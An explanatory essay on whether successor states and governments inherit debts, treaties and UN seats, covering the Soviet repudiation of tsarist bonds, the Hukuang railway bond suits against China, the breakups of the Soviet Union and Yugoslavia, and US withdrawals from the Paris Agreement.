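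Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister, defended the refusal in a speech quoted in International Viewpoint's *Genoa 1922 proposals and counter proposals on the Tsarist debt*. He argued that revolutions bring "a new juridical status in home and foreign relations", and that revolutionary governments need not respect the obligations of governments that have lapsed. He added that several of the powers present had gone through revolutions themselves, and that more than one had repudiated debts without being shunned by other states.

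Unlike the debtors in Aristotle's *Politics*, Chicherin explicitly claimed that a change of regime cancels obligations. But he did not defend the claim, and it would have undermined any treaty the Soviet government hoped to sign at Genoa.

Foreign troops had fought on Russian soil after the revolution, so the Soviet government could make a counterclaim for its own losses without relying on any right inherited from the tsar.

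The two sides were closer in practice than in principle. The Soviet government had refused all debts contracted after 1 August 1914, when Germany declared war on Russia, and the creditor governments offered to reduce the wartime debts, according to International Viewpoint's *In 1922 creditor powers again attempt to subjugate the Soviets*. That left the pre-war bonds, held mostly by French investors, in dispute. The Soviets complained in their reply that May, published by the Office of the Historian, that the powers had put "the interests of the past", which affected only certain groups of foreigners, ahead of everyone's future. The conference ended without an agreement.

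Two years later a Labour government in Britain signed a treaty with Moscow and was about to guarantee a Soviet loan, although the repudiation still stood. The Conservatives won the next election and refused to ratify the treaty, according to International Viewpoint's *Reasserting debt repudiation ends with success*.

The Soviet Union settled with Britain on 15 July 1986, and Russia, which had taken its place, settled with France in 1997. An International Viewpoint article that favours repudiation puts the British settlement at 1.6 per cent of the bonds' updated value. France received $400 million between 1997 and 2000, about 1 per cent of what it had claimed for its citizens.

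Any settlement looks tiny as a percentage of the debt's updated value, which includes seventy years of growth on paper. The French settlement can also be compared with the original investment. A French office estimated in 1918 that investors had put 15 to 18 billion francs into Russian shares and bonds before the war. At the pre-war rate of about 5.18 francs to the dollar, this was $2.9 to $3.5 billion, so the settlement returned roughly 12 to 14 per cent of the money, without interest. But American prices had risen about sixteenfold since 1914, so the investors' heirs got back a little under 1 per cent in purchasing power. The settlement came to $250 for each of the 1.6 million people who had registered claims in 1919.

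### The Hukuang railway bonds

China's best-known unpaid debt dates from 1911, the last year of the Qing dynasty. The imperial government sold £6 million of 5 per cent bonds through British, German, French and American banks and used the money to build the Hukuang Railway, the final link in a line between Beijing and Canton. The history of the bonds comes from *Jackson v. People's Republic of China* (1982), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama.

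A revolution replaced the empire with a republic in 1912, a few months after the bonds went on sale. The Republic of China paid the interest on time until December 1930, then made only two half-payments, in June 1937 and June 1938, though it kept paying some other imperial bonds until 1939. In the spring of 1937 it offered to postpone repayment of the principal from 1951 to 1976. The bondholders had not accepted when Japan invaded that July, and the plan lapsed. In August 1947, during the civil war against the Communists, the Republic's prime minister pledged China's "honourable intention to repay" its pre-war foreign loans once its finances improved.

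The Republic behaved as the continuity rule requires, although it had overthrown the borrower. It accepted the debt as China's, fell behind when it was short of money, and tried to renegotiate. It also had a practical motive in 1947, since the same statement said China would need economic help from abroad.

The Communists won in 1949 and founded the People's Republic, while the government of the Republic of China retreated to Taiwan. According to Luo and Xiao's *Confirming the Obvious* (2021), the People's Republic has refused since 1953 to pay any public debt of the empire or the Republic, and its finance and foreign ministries confirmed this policy in 1982.

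China made one exception in 1987, when it agreed to pay British bondholders part of what they claimed as part of its negotiations over the return of Hong Kong, the Taipei Times (2002) reported. American holders of the same kinds of bonds received nothing. *Beijing Wants Its Money From 1997*, an appeal on their behalf by the lobby group Coalition for Prosperous America, attributes the British deal to pressure from Margaret Thatcher's government, which kept Chinese borrowers out of London's capital market until China settled.

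### What American courts decided

American holders of Hukuang bonds, led by Russell Jackson, sued the People's Republic in Alabama in 1979 over bonds with a claimed value of $41.3 million. China did not appear, and on 1 September 1982 the court entered a default judgment against it. The court held that the People's Republic was the successor government to the imperial one "and, therefore, the successor to its obligations". For the general rule, it quoted Moore, whom Taft had also quoted in the Tinoco award. It took the quotation from a 1927 American judgment in a case involving Russia.

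China then sent the United States a diplomatic note in 1983 rejecting the debts, and its lawyers came to court to contest the judgment. In 1984 the court dismissed the case because China was immune. The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 allows people to sue a foreign state in American courts over some of its commercial dealings, but the court decided that the Act did not apply to bonds sold in 1911, when foreign states had complete immunity. An appeals court agreed in 1986.

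The Supreme Court removed that obstacle in 2004, when it held in another case that the Act applies to earlier events. Bondholders tried again, but most old Chinese bonds had too little connection with the United States to overcome China's immunity. In one suit, Courthouse News reported, two people claimed nearly $2.4 billion on bonds issued in 1913. A judge in Manhattan again found China immune. Luo and Xiao think the Hukuang bonds have a better chance than most because American banks helped issue them, but that the time limit for suing has almost certainly expired.

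Noble Capital, a company incorporated a month before it sued in 2023, looked for a way round the time limit. It claimed more than $11.5 billion on bonds issued between 1898 and 1913, whose priority clauses barred any later loan from ranking ahead of them or equal to them. China had sold dollar bonds in 2020 and 2021, some of them to American institutions. Noble argued that each sale was a new breach of these clauses, committed partly on American soil. It also pointed out that China had waived its immunity for any action "in connection with" the new bonds.

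On 15 September 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both of Noble's arguments in *Noble Capital LLC v. People's Republic of China*. Judge Amir Ali found that Noble's real complaint was China's failure to pay the old bonds, which had happened in China. Noble had conceded that the priority clauses would no longer apply if China had paid. Ali also found that the waiver did not apply, because Noble was suing for breach of the old bonds' terms, and China had plainly not meant to waive immunity for debts it had been repudiating for some seventy years.

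Noble has appealed. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Does China Have to Pay Qing Dynasty Bonds?*, Noble would have struggled even without China's immunity. The last of the old bonds matured in 1960, so the deadline to sue had passed by 1972. The new bonds are also unsecured, so they don't reduce the customs revenue and taxes pledged for the old ones.

None of these dismissals contradicts the Alabama court's 1982 ruling on who owes the money, because a court that finds a state immune has no power to decide whether the state owes anything. But the 1982 ruling is not strong authority for the bondholders, since the judge heard only their side.

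### Keeping the property and refusing the debts

If either government had really been a new state, it would have had to start again in other respects too.

| | Soviet Russia | People's Republic of China |
|---|---|---|
| Borders | Regained much of the empire by force, but recognised Finland, Poland and the Baltic states | Claims the territory of the Republic, including Taiwan |
| Treaties | Annulled the tsar's secret treaties and chose which others to keep | Announced in 1949 that it would keep, revise or drop each treaty on its merits |
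| Property | Kept a share in running the Chinese Eastern Railway, which the tsar's government had built across Manchuria | Kept the railways that foreign loans had paid for |
| Seats | Joined the League of Nations in 1934 as a new member, since the empire had never belonged | Took over China's existing seat at the United Nations in 1971 |

China did not act like a new state, which would have had to apply to join the United Nations. Luo and Xiao report that the People's Republic has always regarded itself as the sole legitimate successor to the rights and obligations of the empire and the Republic. The Soviet record is more mixed, because the Bolsheviks gave up territory and renounced some of the tsar's gains. But an existing state can do both, and Soviet diplomats did not treat Russia's property abroad as belonging to a state that no longer existed.

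Hamilton argued in 1793 that whoever becomes master of a nation's property must pay its debts. The creditors at Genoa took a similar view. Under one clause of their note, reported in Papers Past's *Genoa Conference*, money that earlier Russian governments had left in Allied countries would go to the governments that had lent to Russia during the war, and this would reduce the Soviet debt.

This objection defeats Chicherin's general argument. A government that claims the old state's railway because it represents the same country cannot refuse to pay for the track by saying that the country is new. It can still contest particular debts, such as a loan that the old government signed under threat. Luo and Xiao think China could plead duress, among other defences, if a court ever heard the case.

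Property and debts do not always pass together in law. Under the 1983 convention, a former colony receives the public buildings without the debts. The delegates of 1905 made a roughly similar argument when they compared the tsar's rule to the government of conquered territory. But Russians were members of the state that borrowed, and the comparison is a weaker reason to excuse them from repaying a loan for railways than from repaying one that paid for troops to shoot strikers.

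It therefore makes sense to judge the loans separately, although both governments rejected them all. The case for paying is strongest for the Hukuang bonds, because the Alabama court found in 1982 that the railway they financed was still an essential part of China's network. On Madison's test of benefits received, China owed at least something for it. *The Emperor's Old Bonds* (Chen et al., 2021) concludes that the doctrine of odious debt, which China supports, would be unlikely to protect it in a suit that had overcome the other obstacles. Other imperial bonds paid for war indemnities, which benefited the population much less clearly, although the payments did buy peace. In Russia, the 1906 loan is the easiest to justify refusing, since it propped up the tsar just after the 1905 revolution and after a public warning.

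### What the refusals cost

According to New Books Network's summary of *Rethinking Sovereign Debt* (2014), the legal scholar Odette Lienau disputes the view that governments usually pay their predecessors' debts because they expect lenders to punish them if they don't. She finds it strange that the world can put a fallen regime's leaders on trial for crimes against their people and still ask those people to "repay the fallen regime's debts".

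In her view, how lenders react to a repudiation has depended on the politics of the time, their own interests, and how keenly they were competing for business. A refusal to pay damages a borrower's reputation only if lenders take it as a sign that the borrower breaks its word. If lenders accepted that a people does not owe what a tyrant borrowed, they could distinguish a "principled default" from an ordinary one and go on lending. Continuity would then be a convention that lenders and governments could change.

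Britain's treatment of the Soviet Union in 1924 supports her. The British government was ready to guarantee a loan before that year's election, and its successor was not, although the debts and the repudiation had not changed. China's experience also supports her. The British government chose to keep London's market closed to Chinese borrowers in the 1980s, while American institutions bought Chinese bonds in 2020 even though the Hukuang debt was still unpaid.

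Portugal's experience counts against Lienau. In 1834 the Portuguese government repudiated bonds that Dom Miguel, the loser of a civil war, had issued to fight it. The default was about as principled as lenders are likely to see. Oosterlinck reports that the Paris stock exchange stayed open to new Portuguese loans, but French bondholders organised a boycott that made them hard to sell. Portugal reached an agreement with the bondholders in 1891. Lienau could reply that the boycott depended on organised creditors, as her theory would predict, but for more than fifty years the principle behind the default did not protect Portugal.

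Lenders would also have trouble recognising a principled refusal, because every government that repudiates a debt offers a principled reason. The Bolsheviks' reason covered loans for railways as well as loans for repression. A lender who cannot tell a selective refusal from a general one will charge both kinds of borrower more. Lienau's proposal would therefore need a trusted judge of individual debts, as Sack's doctrine does.

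Éric Toussaint, a campaigner for debt cancellation, draws a stronger conclusion than Lienau's from the Soviet case and others. In *La répudiation des dettes dans les pays du Nord (1797-1918)*, Toussaint (2026) argues that lenders do not boycott a repudiating country for long. Russia and China do show that exclusion need not be permanent, and that a large country can leave a debt unpaid for decades and then settle cheaply when it wants something from the creditors' government.

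Russia and China are poor evidence about what repudiation costs an ordinary borrower. Bonin (2018), in *Les emprunts russes sur la place de Paris*, calls the Soviet repudiation exceptionally radical. It came with the seizure of foreign businesses and a civil war in which troops from creditor countries took part. Western governments had many other reasons to restrict credit to Moscow and Beijing, and the Soviet and Chinese governments distrusted foreign capital. Nobody can say what interest rate either would have paid if it had honoured the bonds and done everything else the same.

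Two studies that Oosterlinck cites found that countries which had defaulted in the 1930s got no worse terms in the 1970s. But those countries had mostly missed payments on debts they still acknowledged, so the findings don't show how lenders treat governments that repudiate debts. A state that needs a foreign loan soon, and has neither Russia's size nor a territory like Hong Kong to negotiate over, could not safely assume that lenders would treat it as they eventually treated China.

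## The Soviet Union and Yugoslavia: which new state counts as the old one

The People's Republic of China could take over China's seat at the United Nations because only the government had changed. When the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up in 1991 and 1992, it was less clear whether any state was left to hold their seats. Russia claimed to be the same state as the Soviet Union, and other countries agreed. Serbia and Montenegro, the two Yugoslav republics that stayed together after the others left, claimed to be the same state as Yugoslavia but were refused. They joined the UN as a new member in 2000.

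### How Russia kept the Soviet seat

On 8 December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus declared that the Soviet Union no longer existed. They founded the Commonwealth of Independent States, a loose association that eight more republics joined on 21 December at Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan. The members agreed there that Russia should keep the Soviet Union's place in the UN, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. Three days later President Boris Yeltsin informed the UN Secretary-General that Russia was continuing the Soviet membership and asked him to change the name. The UN made the change without a vote, and no member objected.

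This was hard to reconcile with the republics' recent declaration that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist, since that would leave no membership for anyone to continue. If Russia was instead the same state as the Soviet Union, then the other republics had seceded from it and the union had not been dissolved.

The Council of Europe (1998) gathered documents from sixteen of its members for a draft report on how they had handled the break-ups, and only a few of the documents explicitly state that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist. Belgium and the Netherlands applied the idea of continuity most strictly. They recognised other former republics as new states but saw no need to recognise Russia, because they already had relations with it. Sweden recognised Russia as an independent state but also described it as taking the Soviet Union's place.

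Governments had good practical reasons to accept Russia's claim. Russia promised to honour all Soviet treaties, including those that limited nuclear weapons. Leaving the Soviet Union's permanent seat on the Security Council empty would also have been a problem, because the UN Charter provides no procedure for choosing a replacement.

Russia's status has also exposed it to legal claims. According to Kohen and Dumberry's *State Succession and State Responsibility in the Context of Investor-State Dispute Settlement*, foreign investors have brought five cases against Russia under Soviet investment treaties. Every tribunal held that Russia, as the continuing state, was still bound. An investor who sues one of the other former republics under a Soviet treaty usually has to show that the republic and the treaty partner agreed, at least tacitly, to keep the treaty in force.

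### Why Yugoslavia's claim failed

Slovenia and Croatia declared independence in June 1991, and Macedonia and Bosnia followed. On 27 April 1992 Serbia and Montenegro proclaimed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia. They declared that it continued the legal personality of the old socialist federation and would keep all its international commitments.

The European Community had already asked a panel of judges, chaired by the French lawyer Robert Badinter, for legal opinions on the break-up. In November 1991 the Badinter Commission found that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution", because its federal bodies no longer represented all the republics or had effective power. In July 1992 it found that the dissolution was complete, because new states now governed most of the old federation's territory and people. It concluded that Serbia and Montenegro together were also a new state, one of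 five equal successors.

The UN reached a similar result less clearly. In September 1992 the Security Council stated that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist. The General Assembly then decided that Serbia and Montenegro could not continue its membership automatically, should apply to join, and could not take part in the Assembly's work in the meantime. But the UN's legal counsel advised that the decision neither ended nor suspended Yugoslavia's membership, and the old flag and nameplate stayed in place at the UN in New York. This arrangement lasted until Slobodan Milošević lost power in October 2000. The new government dropped the claim to continuity, and the UN admitted the country on 1 November.

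Population and territory explain only part of the difference in treatment. The table uses censuses from around the time of each break-up.

| Possible continuing state | Share of the people | Share of the land | Position of the other republics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1991 | 51% | 76% | Ten of the other fourteen supported it at Alma-Ata | Continuing state |
| Serbia and Montenegro, 1992 | 44% | 40% | All four objected | New state |
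| Czech Republic, 1993 | 66% | 62% | Slovakia and the Czech Republic agreed that neither would continue | New state |
| Serbia, 2006 | Over 90% | 86% | Montenegro had agreed in advance | Continuing state |

Russia had a larger share of its former state's population than Serbia and Montenegro had of Yugoslavia's. But the Czech Republic, with two-thirds of Czechoslovakia's people, could have made a respectable claim to be the same state and did not. A state can also continue with a minority of its old population. Pakistan lost more than half its people when Bangladesh broke away in 1971, yet it remained the same state and kept its UN membership.

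The leading modern test comes from James Crawford, a scholar of statehood who later became a judge of the International Court of Justice. He held that a state continues as long as an identifiable political community still holds a significant part of its territory and people. This need not be a majority either, so Serbia and Montenegro might have passed with two-fifths of the land. But the test also requires the surviving community to be the same one, and this was in dispute. Belgrade argued that four republics had seceded from a surviving Yugoslavia, while those republics argued that the federation had dissolved.

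The war in Bosnia made governments less willing to take Belgrade's side. In *Room for ‘State continuity’ in international law?*, Ziemele, a former doctoral student of Crawford's, cites his view that Serbia did not receive the "legal and moral advantage" of continuity because of the grave humanitarian situation it had created. Ziemele thinks this reflects a wider change in how states decide on recognition. They consider whether a claimant has respected international law as well as whether it controls territory.

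That is a believable account of governments' motives, but a state does not normally lose its identity by committing aggression. Nobody suggested that Iraq had become a different state when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Belgrade's conduct could count against its claim only because the break-up had already put Yugoslavia's identity in doubt.

Agreement among the republics accounts for the four cases better than size or conduct does. Where the other republics accepted one claimant, foreign governments did too, since they had little reason to contest a settlement the parties had made. In 2006 Serbia became the continuing state of its union with Montenegro because the union's constitution had provided that if one member left, the other would keep the union's international standing.

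Recognition by outsiders still mattered, though its legal role is disputed. Under the declaratory theory, recognition only acknowledges that a state exists, while under the constitutive theory it makes the state a member of the community of states. Most European governments leaned towards the declaratory theory until December 1991, when the European Community set conditions for recognising new states in eastern Europe, including respect for minorities and existing frontiers. The Council of Europe report describes this as a return to the constitutive theory in practice.

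Acceptance cannot be the whole test of continuity, though. A foreign ministry deciding whether to accept Russia's claim to be the Soviet Union gets no help from a rule that makes the claim true if foreign ministries accept it. The officials need some other reason, such as the size of the territory, the wishes of the other republics, or the convenience of having a state to perform the treaties. In 1991 all of these favoured Russia, and in 1992 most of them counted against Belgrade.

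### Czechoslovakia and the Baltic states

Czechoslovakia dissolved by agreement at the end of 1992, and the Czech Republic and Slovakia joined the UN as new members in January 1993. Both accepted that they would generally remain bound by the old federation's treaties. Their one notable quarrel about identity was over the Czechoslovak flag, which the Czech Republic kept even though a federal law barred both successors from using the old state's symbols.

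Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania claimed to be the same states that the Soviet Union had occupied in 1940. This was a bolder claim than Russia's, because for most of the next half-century no government of theirs had controlled any of the territory. They therefore did not regard themselves as successors of the Soviet Union. They claimed no Soviet property, stayed out of the negotiations over Soviet debts, and were not held to Soviet treaties.

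Many Western governments had prepared the way for this by never accepting the annexation as lawful. Britain had acknowledged Soviet control but refused to recognise Soviet title. Sweden, by contrast, recognised the annexation in 1940 and 1941, and the Netherlands did so by implication in 1942, when it recognised the Soviet Union without reservation about the Baltic states. Both nevertheless restored relations with the Baltic states in 1991, and the Dutch government stated that it would not treat them as successors to the Soviet Union.

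Governments accepted the Baltic claim mainly on the legal principle that an illegal occupation does not end a state, however long it lasts. Otherwise an occupier would gain by staying. They had applied the same principle to Kuwait, which nearly all of them continued to recognise while Iraq held it, though that occupation lasted months and the Baltic one decades. Ziemele traces the claim mainly to a strong sense of having suffered one of the gravest breaches of international law, but also to a felt need to return to the states' original identity. Latvia restored its 1922 constitution, which by Aristotle's criterion would help to make it the old state again.

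Rising seas may leave a state with no habitable land, which no occupier has done. The International Law Commission's *Final report of the Study Group on sea-level rise* (2025) describes the effects on low-lying and small island states as increasingly direct. In an advisory opinion on climate change in July 2025, the International Court of Justice stated that once a state exists, the disappearance of one of its constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood." Territory is one of those elements, so a country that lost all its land could remain a state. If it did, the ordinary rule of continuity suggests that it would keep its treaties, its UN seat and its debts. But the Court's wording is cautious, and it did not explain how long a state could last without land or who would have to go on recognising it.

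### How the debts were divided

The Soviet republics began to divide the foreign debt before the Soviet Union formally ended. An agreement of 4 December 1991 gave each republic a percentage of the debts and assets, based on its share of the union's population, national income and foreign trade.

| Republic | Share | Republic | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 61.34% | Moldova | 1.29% |
| Ukraine | 16.37% | Latvia | 1.14% |
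| Belarus | 4.13% | Kyrgyzstan | 0.95% |
| Kazakhstan | 3.86% | Armenia | 0.86% |
| Uzbekistan | 3.27% | Tajikistan | 0.82% |
| Azerbaijan | 1.64% | Turkmenistan | 0.70% |
| Georgia | 1.62% | Estonia | 0.62% |
| Lithuania | 1.41% | | |

The agreement also made the republics jointly and severally liable, so a creditor could demand the whole debt from any of them and leave it to recover the rest from the others. This protected lenders if a republic could not pay, but it exposed a small country like Armenia to a bill more than a hundred times its own share. The Baltic states refused to take part.

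The division did not work well, because most of the republics had little foreign currency. Russia then offered to take all the debts and all the Soviet property abroad, after which neither side would owe the other anything. Most republics accepted this offer, known as the zero option. The Paris Club, a group of governments that negotiate jointly with debtor countries, also preferred to deal with one debtor. Ukraine signed an agreement on these terms in 1994, but its parliament never ratified it, and Ukraine went on claiming a share of the foreign assets. Russia made the last payment on the Soviet Union's foreign debt in 2017, to Bosnia, for money the Soviet Union had owed to Yugoslavia.

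None of Yugoslavia's republics volunteered in this way. In December 1992 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) decided that the old federation had ceased to be a member and divided its assets and liabilities in the Fund among five successors. Each could take up its share of the membership only if it accepted its share of the debt. In 2001 the five states signed an agreement on succession that divided most of the federation's financial assets abroad using different percentages from the IMF's.

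| Successor | Share of 1991 population | IMF share (1992) | Share of foreign financial assets (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serbia and Montenegro | 44% | 36.52% | 38% |
| Croatia | 20% | 28.49% | 23% |
| Slovenia | 8% | 16.39% | 16% |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 19% | 13.20% | 15.5% |
| Macedonia | 9% | 5.40% | 7.5% |

The IMF plainly considered wealth as well as population. Slovenia, the richest republic, took about twice its share by population, and Macedonia took little more than half of its share. Dividing debt by ability to pay is one reasonable meaning of the "equitable proportion" in the 1983 convention. The Czechs and Slovaks divided their debt by population, which charges every citizen the same amount and suits republics with fairly similar incomes.

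The Council of Europe report describes Yugoslavia's federal debts as relatively small. Property was harder to settle, and the republics would not settle the debts without also settling property. Belgrade wanted a wide definition of state property, which would have meant dividing more of what the other republics held. Belgrade was able to reach the 2001 agreement after it gave up its claim to be the old federation. For debts traceable to a particular place, the five successor states agreed that the state where the final beneficiary was located should pay, which is close to Madison's test of benefits received.

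Whether a state counted as the old one therefore affected its UN seat more than its debts. Russia was the continuing state, but under the 1983 rule for secessions the departing republics would still have owed equitable shares of the Soviet debt. Russia took on the whole debt because it agreed to do so in exchange for the assets. Serbia and Montenegro lost their claim to be Yugoslavia but still had to pay more than a third of what Yugoslavia owed the IMF.

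### Serbia before the International Court

The International Court of Justice can normally hear a case only between parties to its Statute, and every UN member is automatically a party. Between 1992 and 2000, the UN left it unclear whether the government in Belgrade represented a member, and the judges had to deal with the consequences for more than twenty years.

Bosnia sued in March 1993, alleging that Belgrade was responsible for genocide. In July 1996 the Court held that it had jurisdiction under the Genocide Convention, which the old Yugoslavia had joined. It relied on Belgrade's promise in April 1992 to keep the federation's commitments. It did not examine whether Belgrade was a UN member, and neither side had asked it to. Belgrade was claiming membership at the UN at the time, so it could hardly have argued the opposite in court.

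In April 1999, during the Kosovo war, Belgrade sued ten NATO countries that were bombing it. Eight of the cases were still open in December 2004, after the country had joined the UN as a new member and renamed itself Serbia and Montenegro. The Court dismissed all eight. It reasoned that a state admitted to the UN in November 2000 could not have been a member in 1999, and so had not been a party to the Court's Statute when it sued.

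This reasoning seemed to defeat Bosnia's case too. As Belgrade's lawyers argued, a state that had no access to the Court in 1999 had none in 1993 either. In February 2007 the Court replied that its 1996 decision on jurisdiction was final between the two parties. That decision had necessarily implied that Belgrade could appear before the Court, even though the judges had not discussed the point, and neither party could reopen the question. The Court then held that Serbia had not itself committed genocide, but had failed to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995 and to punish those responsible.

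The two rulings are procedurally consistent, because a court's decision binds only the parties to the case, and the NATO countries had no earlier ruling in their cases that could bind anyone. There is also a good argument for finality, since Bosnia had spent more than ten years on a case that the Court had said could go ahead. But finality determines only who may reopen a question, not whether the answer was correct, and the 2004 reasoning implies that the 1996 answer was probably wrong.

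Croatia had sued in July 1999 and had no earlier ruling in its favour. In 2008 the Court voted ten to seven to let that case continue as well. Serbia had been a UN member since 2000, and the majority thought it pointless to make Croatia file the same papers again. This was sensible, but it fitted poorly with the dismissal of Serbia's own cases against NATO states, since Serbia had joined the UN long before the Court ruled on those. The judges explained that Belgrade had shown no clear wish to pursue those claims afresh.

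By now both sides had changed their arguments about whether Belgrade's state was the old Yugoslavia. In 1992 Belgrade had claimed that it was, in order to keep its UN seat, but after 2000 it argued that it was a new state and therefore outside the Court's jurisdiction. Bosnia and Croatia had opposed the claim to continuity, but their cases before the Court depended on Belgrade being bound by a treaty that the old Yugoslavia had signed.

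Before the 2007 judgment, the state had shrunk again when Montenegro became independent. The Court treated Serbia as the only respondent, because Serbia was the continuing state and Montenegro had not consented to take part. The judgment imposed no duties on Montenegro, although Montenegro had belonged to the state that failed to act over Srebrenica.

### Who answers for a wrong when the wrongdoer is gone

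A continuing state remains responsible for what it did before it lost territory. Responsibility is much less clear when the state that committed the wrong no longer exists. Kaplane (2020), in *Succession of States in Respect of State Responsibility*, considers a state whose officials break international law shortly before it dissolves into two. If the two new states agree on who should bear responsibility for the breach, their agreement applies, but no treaty provides a rule for when they disagree.

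Croatia's case raised this problem because much of the violence it complained of, including the destruction of Vukovar, took place in 1991, before Serbia and Montenegro proclaimed their federation on 27 April 1992. In February 2015 the Court held that the new federation could not itself have broken the Genocide Convention before that date, since it did not yet exist and was not a party. Croatia argued in the alternative that the old Yugoslavia had broken the Convention and that its responsibility had passed to Serbia.

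The Court agreed, by eleven votes to six, that it could consider this argument. It would have to decide whether the acts had taken place and were contrary to the Convention, whether they were acts of the old Yugoslavia, and whether Serbia had inherited responsibility for them. It did not reach the last question because it found that Croatia had not proved the intent to destroy a group, which genocide requires, so there was no responsibility to inherit. The judgment therefore leaves open whether a new state can inherit responsibility for a wrong.

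Two other cases suggest that obligations can be inherited, but each had a special basis. In 1997, in the dispute over a dam project on the Danube, the Court held that Slovakia might have to compensate Hungary for Czechoslovakia's wrongs as well as its own, because the two states had agreed to treat Slovakia as the sole successor for that project. In *Bijelić v. Montenegro and Serbia* (2009), a family in Montenegro's capital could not get officials to enforce an eviction order. The European Court of Human Rights held Montenegro responsible, including for the years before independence. Montenegro's own authorities had been at fault throughout, so it was answering for their conduct more than for another state's.

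Under the older doctrine, responsibility for a state's wrongful acts does not pass to its successors. The reasoning is that a new state did not commit the wrong, and its government may have fought the people who did. But if the state that committed the wrong has dissolved, its victims have nobody to sue, while the successors keep its public buildings, gold and embassies. Under this doctrine, governments that denied Serbia the benefits of being the same state as the old Yugoslavia also weakened the case for holding it responsible for the old Yugoslavia's acts.

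The International Law Commission took up the subject in 2017, with the Czech lawyer Pavel Šturma in charge. In *First report on succession of States in respect of State responsibility*, Šturma (2017) surveyed practice and concluded provisionally that international law did not support a general rule against inheritance. He did not propose a general rule in favour of it either, but wanted different rules for different kinds of succession, which would apply only where the states concerned had not agreed otherwise.

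He also argued that if, before the break-up, a tribunal had fixed the compensation for a wrong or the wrongdoing state had admitted a definite sum, the money was already a debt and the rules on state debts should govern it. An undecided claim would fall under separate rules on responsibility. This distinction can make the outcome depend on how fast a tribunal works. Suppose that a federation bombs a neighbour's bridge and dissolves two years later. If arbitrators had awarded the neighbour $10 million before the dissolution, the successors would share that debt, but if the case was still undecided, the older doctrine would leave the neighbour with nothing.

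Other members of the Commission doubted there was enough practice to support such rules. Patel (2025), in *Draft report of the Working Group on succession of States*, records their objections. The known cases were few, varied and politically sensitive, and did not come from all regions. Many were settlements, and states that agree to pay may be making a bargain rather than obeying a rule they think binding. Members also disagreed about whether Šturma was describing existing law or proposing new law, and about how far a wrong resembles a debt.

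*A critical analysis of the work of the ILC on state succession* recounts that by 2022 Šturma had written five reports and the Commission had provisionally adopted a set of draft guidelines. His mandate ended that year and nobody replaced him. In July 2024 the Commission decided to end the project with a report explaining the difficulties and the reasons for stopping. Patel notes that abandoning a topic this way departs from the Commission's consistent practice and remains controversial among its members.

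The Commission took note of the working group's report on 13 July 2026 and on 28 July adopted the chapter on the topic for its annual report, according to the International Law Commission's *Seventy-seventh Session (2026) Daily Bulletin* (2026). On 26 October, the General Assembly's legal committee began debating the Commission's work. The Commission never finished the draft guidelines, so a country wronged by a federation that has since dissolved must still persuade a successor state to accept responsibility, or find a court that has jurisdiction and is willing to decide the question the International Court left open in 2015.

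## South Africa and Ecuador: what newly elected governments inherit

A party that wins an election takes office under the same constitution and election laws as the government it replaces. It inherits the state's treaties and loans, and may withdraw from them only as those agreements or the general law allow. South Africa's election of 1994 was a much harder case, because most of the voters had never had a say in who governed them or what the government borrowed. The new government paid the old one's debts anyway. In 2008 an elected government in Ecuador refused to pay bonds that earlier civilian governments had issued.

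### How the United States left the Paris Agreement twice

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries set their own targets for limiting greenhouse gas emissions. The agreement's exit clause appears in the United Nations' *United States of America* (2025), a formal notice to the other parties. A country may give notice of withdrawal once it has been bound by the agreement for three years, and it leaves a year after the UN receives the notice. A United Nations statement (2019) gives the dates of the first US withdrawal, and UN Climate Change's *UN Welcomes US Announcement to Rejoin Paris Agreement* (2021) gives those of the return.

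| Step | President | Acceptance or notice | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | Barack Obama | 3 September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| First withdrawal | Donald Trump | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Return | Joe Biden | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Second withdrawal | Donald Trump | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the three-year rule stopped him from giving notice until November 2019. The withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Biden sent a new acceptance on his first day in office. When Trump returned in 2025, more than three years had passed since Biden's acceptance, so he could give notice within a week. No other country has ever left the agreement, according to *So long, Paris* (Schonhardt, 2026).

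Trump's government then gave notice that it was leaving the parent treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the United States had ratified in 1992. The withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Only parties to the parent treaty may join the Paris Agreement, so a president who wanted to return after that date would have to rejoin both.

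Many treaties have no exit clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a state may leave such a treaty if all the other parties agree. Otherwise it must show that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it, and give twelve months' notice. The convention also lists defects that can invalidate a treaty, including fraud, bribery of a negotiator and the use of force, but a change of government is not among them. A state may plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. This ground is much narrower than the right Hamilton claimed in 1793.

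A state cannot end its duty to repay a loan by giving a year's notice, as it can withdraw from some treaties. It can repay the loan, renegotiate it, or buy back its bonds from holders willing to sell.

### What South Africa owed in 1994

About 19.7 million people voted in South Africa in April 1994, compared with about 2.2 million in the 1989 election for the white chamber of parliament. Nelson Mandela's African National Congress (ANC) won. According to the South African Reserve Bank's *Quarterly economic review*, government debt was R192.1 billion at the end of March, or 48.7 per cent of the country's annual output. Interest payments made up 17.9 per cent of government spending, up from 3.9 per cent in 1975/76.

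The government owed nearly all of this debt to South Africans. Rustomjee (2004), in *South Africa's pathway through financial crisis*, puts the foreign share of central government debt at 2.1 per cent in June 1994, which comes to about R4 billion. It had been 12 per cent in 1985, when Chase Manhattan, an American bank alarmed by the growing violence, refused to renew its loans. The government froze repayments on foreign debt, most of it owed by private firms, and financial sanctions then shut the country out of foreign markets.

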